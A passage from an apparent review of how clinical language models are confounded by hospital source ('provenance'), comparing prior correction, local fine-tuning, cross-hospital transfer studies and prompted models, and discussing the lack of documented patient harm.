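Prior correction is better than hiding the source when the model stays at its training hospitals, their signatures are consistent and someone keeps the rates up to date. Adjustment is safer when nobody knows the current rates or when the signature appears on only some of a hospital's notes. Prior correction can't undo the lower scores of notes that lack the header. It also does nothing after a template change, because the rate hasn't changed and the correction factor is therefore 1.

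A team can combine the two approaches by first removing the source's influence and then adjusting for the local rate. For the source-blind model, the training odds in the formula are the pooled odds, 3/7. At B after the rise, the correction changes the model's prediction from 56% to 75%. The same calculation works for a new hospital, which has no training rate of its own, and the prediction does not depend on a header that might disappear. However, the remedies tested so far rarely make a model completely blind to the source, and probabilities from backdoor adjustment would need recalibrating before this correction.

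### When to train on local notes

Prior correction can't help a model that hasn't learned the terms a hospital uses for the outcome. If staff write "EtOH" and the model has learned only "alcohol", adjusting for the hospital's outcome rate will not rank the right notes highest. Local fine-tuning can improve the ranking because it continues training the model on the hospital's own labelled notes.

Rahman and colleagues compared the model fine-tuned on notes from all four hospitals with separate models fine-tuned for each hospital. All started from the same model, trained on the health system's unlabelled notes. The table gives the AUC on later patients.

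| Hospital | Local training notes | Fine-tuned on all four | Fine-tuned locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 74.6% | 74.0% |
| 2 | 51,545 | 73.0% | 73.2% |
| 3 | 4,502 | 69.9% | 71.6% |
| 4 | 3,451 | 51.2% | 57.2% |

At the smallest hospital, 3,451 local notes were more useful than about 162,000 pooled ones, although the resulting score of 57.2% is still poor. The average gap between predicted and observed rates also shrank at three of the four hospitals, falling from 0.27 to 0.08 at Hospital 3. The team did not test prior correction, which might have achieved some of that improvement with much less work.

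Fine-tuning on a small number of local notes can help when the hospital differs greatly from the training sources. Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, fine-tuned four medical language models on public datasets to mark terms such as diagnoses, tests and treatments, then tested them on notes from a cancer hospital network in Pakistan. F1 scores were at least 15% lower on the Pakistani notes than on the public ones. Fine-tuning on local notes raised them by 7.5% to 15%. The team had labelled only 200 local notes and kept a fifth for testing, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

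The amount of local data probably matters more than the choice of model. *Multi-lingual Multi-institutional Electronic Health Record based Predictive Model* (2026) compares a model that reads records as text with one that needs each institution's data in a common format. Neither was consistently better after fine-tuning on 10% of the target institution's training data. After fine-tuning on all of it, both performed nearly as well as models trained only at that institution.

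A model trained only on one hospital's notes can't learn a difference between hospitals, but it can still learn differences between departments, as happened with emergency and other admissions in MIMIC-III. It also learns the hospital's current positive rate, so its probabilities will need correcting if that rate changes.

### Models that transferred well

Many clinical language models work at a second hospital. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry*, trained a BERT model on operative notes from the Cleveland Clinic's main campus. The model identifies which procedures a surgeon performed, so that staff don't have to enter them in a national registry by hand. For common procedures, its F1 score was 0.886 at the main campus, and 0.887 and 0.924 at two satellite hospitals. The team reports no significant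 difference between sites.

The transfer is more impressive because the hospitals' caseloads differed. Coronary bypass operations made up 35% of cases at the main campus and about 46% at the satellites, and some surgeons worked only at the satellites. However, all three hospitals belong to the same health system. The training notes came from one campus, so this was not a test of pooling. Operative notes also describe procedures fairly directly.

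Lee and colleagues may have reduced the influence of source signatures by removing addresses, names and automatically generated headers from the text and keeping only the sections about the operation. Any team could easily take this precaution before pooling notes, though Lee and colleagues did not measure how much it helped.

Performance varied more with time than with location. When the team held out each version of the registry in turn for testing, AUPRC was at least 0.96 for the later versions but 0.63 for the earliest. They attribute the lower score to changes in surgical practice and in the registry's definitions.

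Transfer can also work between health systems. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on internet text and notes from NYU Langone Health in New York. They fine-tuned one copy to predict readmission from NYU notes and another from the Boston notes in MIMIC-III, then tested both in Boston. The NYU copy's AUC was only 1.2 percentage points lower than the Boston copy's. When they fine-tuned a general-purpose model of similar size, the NYU copy scored 2.5 points higher than the Boston copy, probably because NYU had more labelled notes.

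Agarwal, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of hospital-specific domain adaptation on BERT-based models to classify neuroradiology reports*, used text from two London hospitals but labels from only one. They first trained BERT-type models to fill in missing words in 194,467 unlabelled brain-scan reports from both hospitals. They then fine-tuned the models on labelled reports from King's College Hospital to separate normal scans from abnormal ones. Balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of abnormal and normal reports classified correctly, was 97.0% at King's and 95.5% at the other hospital.

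All the models did better with the extra step than without it. Filling in missing words can teach a model both hospitals' vocabulary without using the outcome labels, and fine-tuning uses labels from only one hospital. The model therefore can't learn a difference in label rates between hospitals, which is the usual source of confounding by provenance. However, the labelled examples show only one hospital's way of describing each abnormality.

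These successes don't show that pooled models are safe. Except in the New York readmission study, the models learned their labels from one hospital or health system at a time. None of the studies reversed the hospitals' positive rates.

### Whether prompting avoids the problem

A hospital can also prompt a general-purpose language model with written instructions instead of training it on labelled notes, as Bhatt and colleagues did with heart-procedure reports at the three Yale hospitals. The model then can't learn the hospitals' positive rates from their labels. This removes the main cause of confounding by provenance, but the hospitals' data can still affect the model. If all the positive examples in a prompt came from hospital A and all the negative ones from hospital B, the model might associate A's notes with the positive label. Mukherjee and colleagues also warn that some models may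 have been trained on the public Boston notes.

Prompting does not guarantee equal performance across hospitals either. The best Yale model did noticeably better at one hospital than at the other two. In the London study, Agarwal and colleagues prompted Meta's Llama 3.0 (70 billion parameters) with instructions and six example reports. Its balanced accuracy was 97.1% at King's and 94.0% at the other hospital. Given that the second hospital's test had only 283 reports, this is about as good as the fine-tuned models. The team still needed labelled reports from King's to refine the prompt and more from both hospitals to check the results.

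A prompted model may help explain why a trained model fails. In Pakistan, Hasheminasab and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, which they had not fine-tuned, scored 3% to 17% higher on the local notes than on the public ones. The local notes were therefore probably not harder to read, and the medical models more likely scored lower on them because of what they had learned from the public data.

*Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* sorts patients' online enquiries into eight categories. On a new platform, the trained model's F1 score fell by 9.8 percentage points, from 0.680 to 0.582. The scores of two prompted models fell by about 20 points, to 0.39, although neither had trained on the first platform. The new enquiries were therefore probably harder to classify, so at least part of the trained model's drop may not have come from its training data. A different mix of categories could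 also have contributed.

Prompted models also did relatively better on unfamiliar notes in *Bridging the Domain Divide* (2026), which tested dividing notes into sections. Models trained on MIMIC-III notes clearly outperformed prompted models on that collection but performed poorly on obstetric notes. The comparison somewhat favours prompting, because the obstetric notes had only 28 section types, compared with 51 in MIMIC-III.

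Prompting works best when the note states the answer. Mukherjee and colleagues tested 46 models on 29 conditions, and the best had F1 scores of about 72%. GPT and Claude models averaged about 93% on high blood pressure, but about 76% on drug abuse. For the models with downloadable weights, a note's institution did not significantly predict precision once the analysis accounted for the condition and other factors. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show that those models detected the conditions equally well at both institutions.

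Specialised psychiatric concepts are harder to detect. *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection* reports poor to moderate results for models given only instructions and asked to find 109 concepts in Spanish-language records.

Predicting a future event is harder still. Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models without fine-tuning on five tasks, including readmission and insurance denial. The best, DeepSeek R1, had an AUC of 94.2% for death in hospital but only 60.4% to 71.1% on the other four tasks. Their own fine-tuned model, several hundred times smaller, did better on all five. A hospital that wants such predictions may still have to train a model, and pooling labelled notes to do so could again introduce confounding.

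Newer models may read notes better than the ones in these studies, most of which date from 2023 to early 2025. But none of the studies varied the positive rates within each hospital, so there is no direct measurement of prompted models' robustness to a provenance shift.

### Evidence of harm to patients

There appears to be no documented case of patient harm traced to confounding by provenance. Ding and colleagues write that it has the "potential" to threaten patient safety, and Ding warns that it can be detrimental after deployment, but both base this on experiments with stored text. The pneumonia X-ray and tissue-slide studies, which are also experiments, show that models can make serious errors when source rates change, but not how often such errors reach a patient or whether a clinician would catch them.

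Some of these models would affect treatment only indirectly. Chen and colleagues intend theirs mainly for public health surveillance, where misleading statistics would cause the harm. After the rates reverse in the two-hospital example, counting flagged notes would give 96 cases at A and none at B, when the true numbers are 40 and 200. A health authority that relied on the count would send extra help to the wrong hospital.

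The lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because this kind of harm would be difficult to trace. A missed note produces no alert, so staff have no reason to review it. If they did find the error, they would need to show that the model would have flagged the same clinical facts written in another hospital's style to attribute it to provenance. A hospital could make this investigation possible by storing each prediction with its note and the model version, and by regularly labelling a random sample of unflagged notes.
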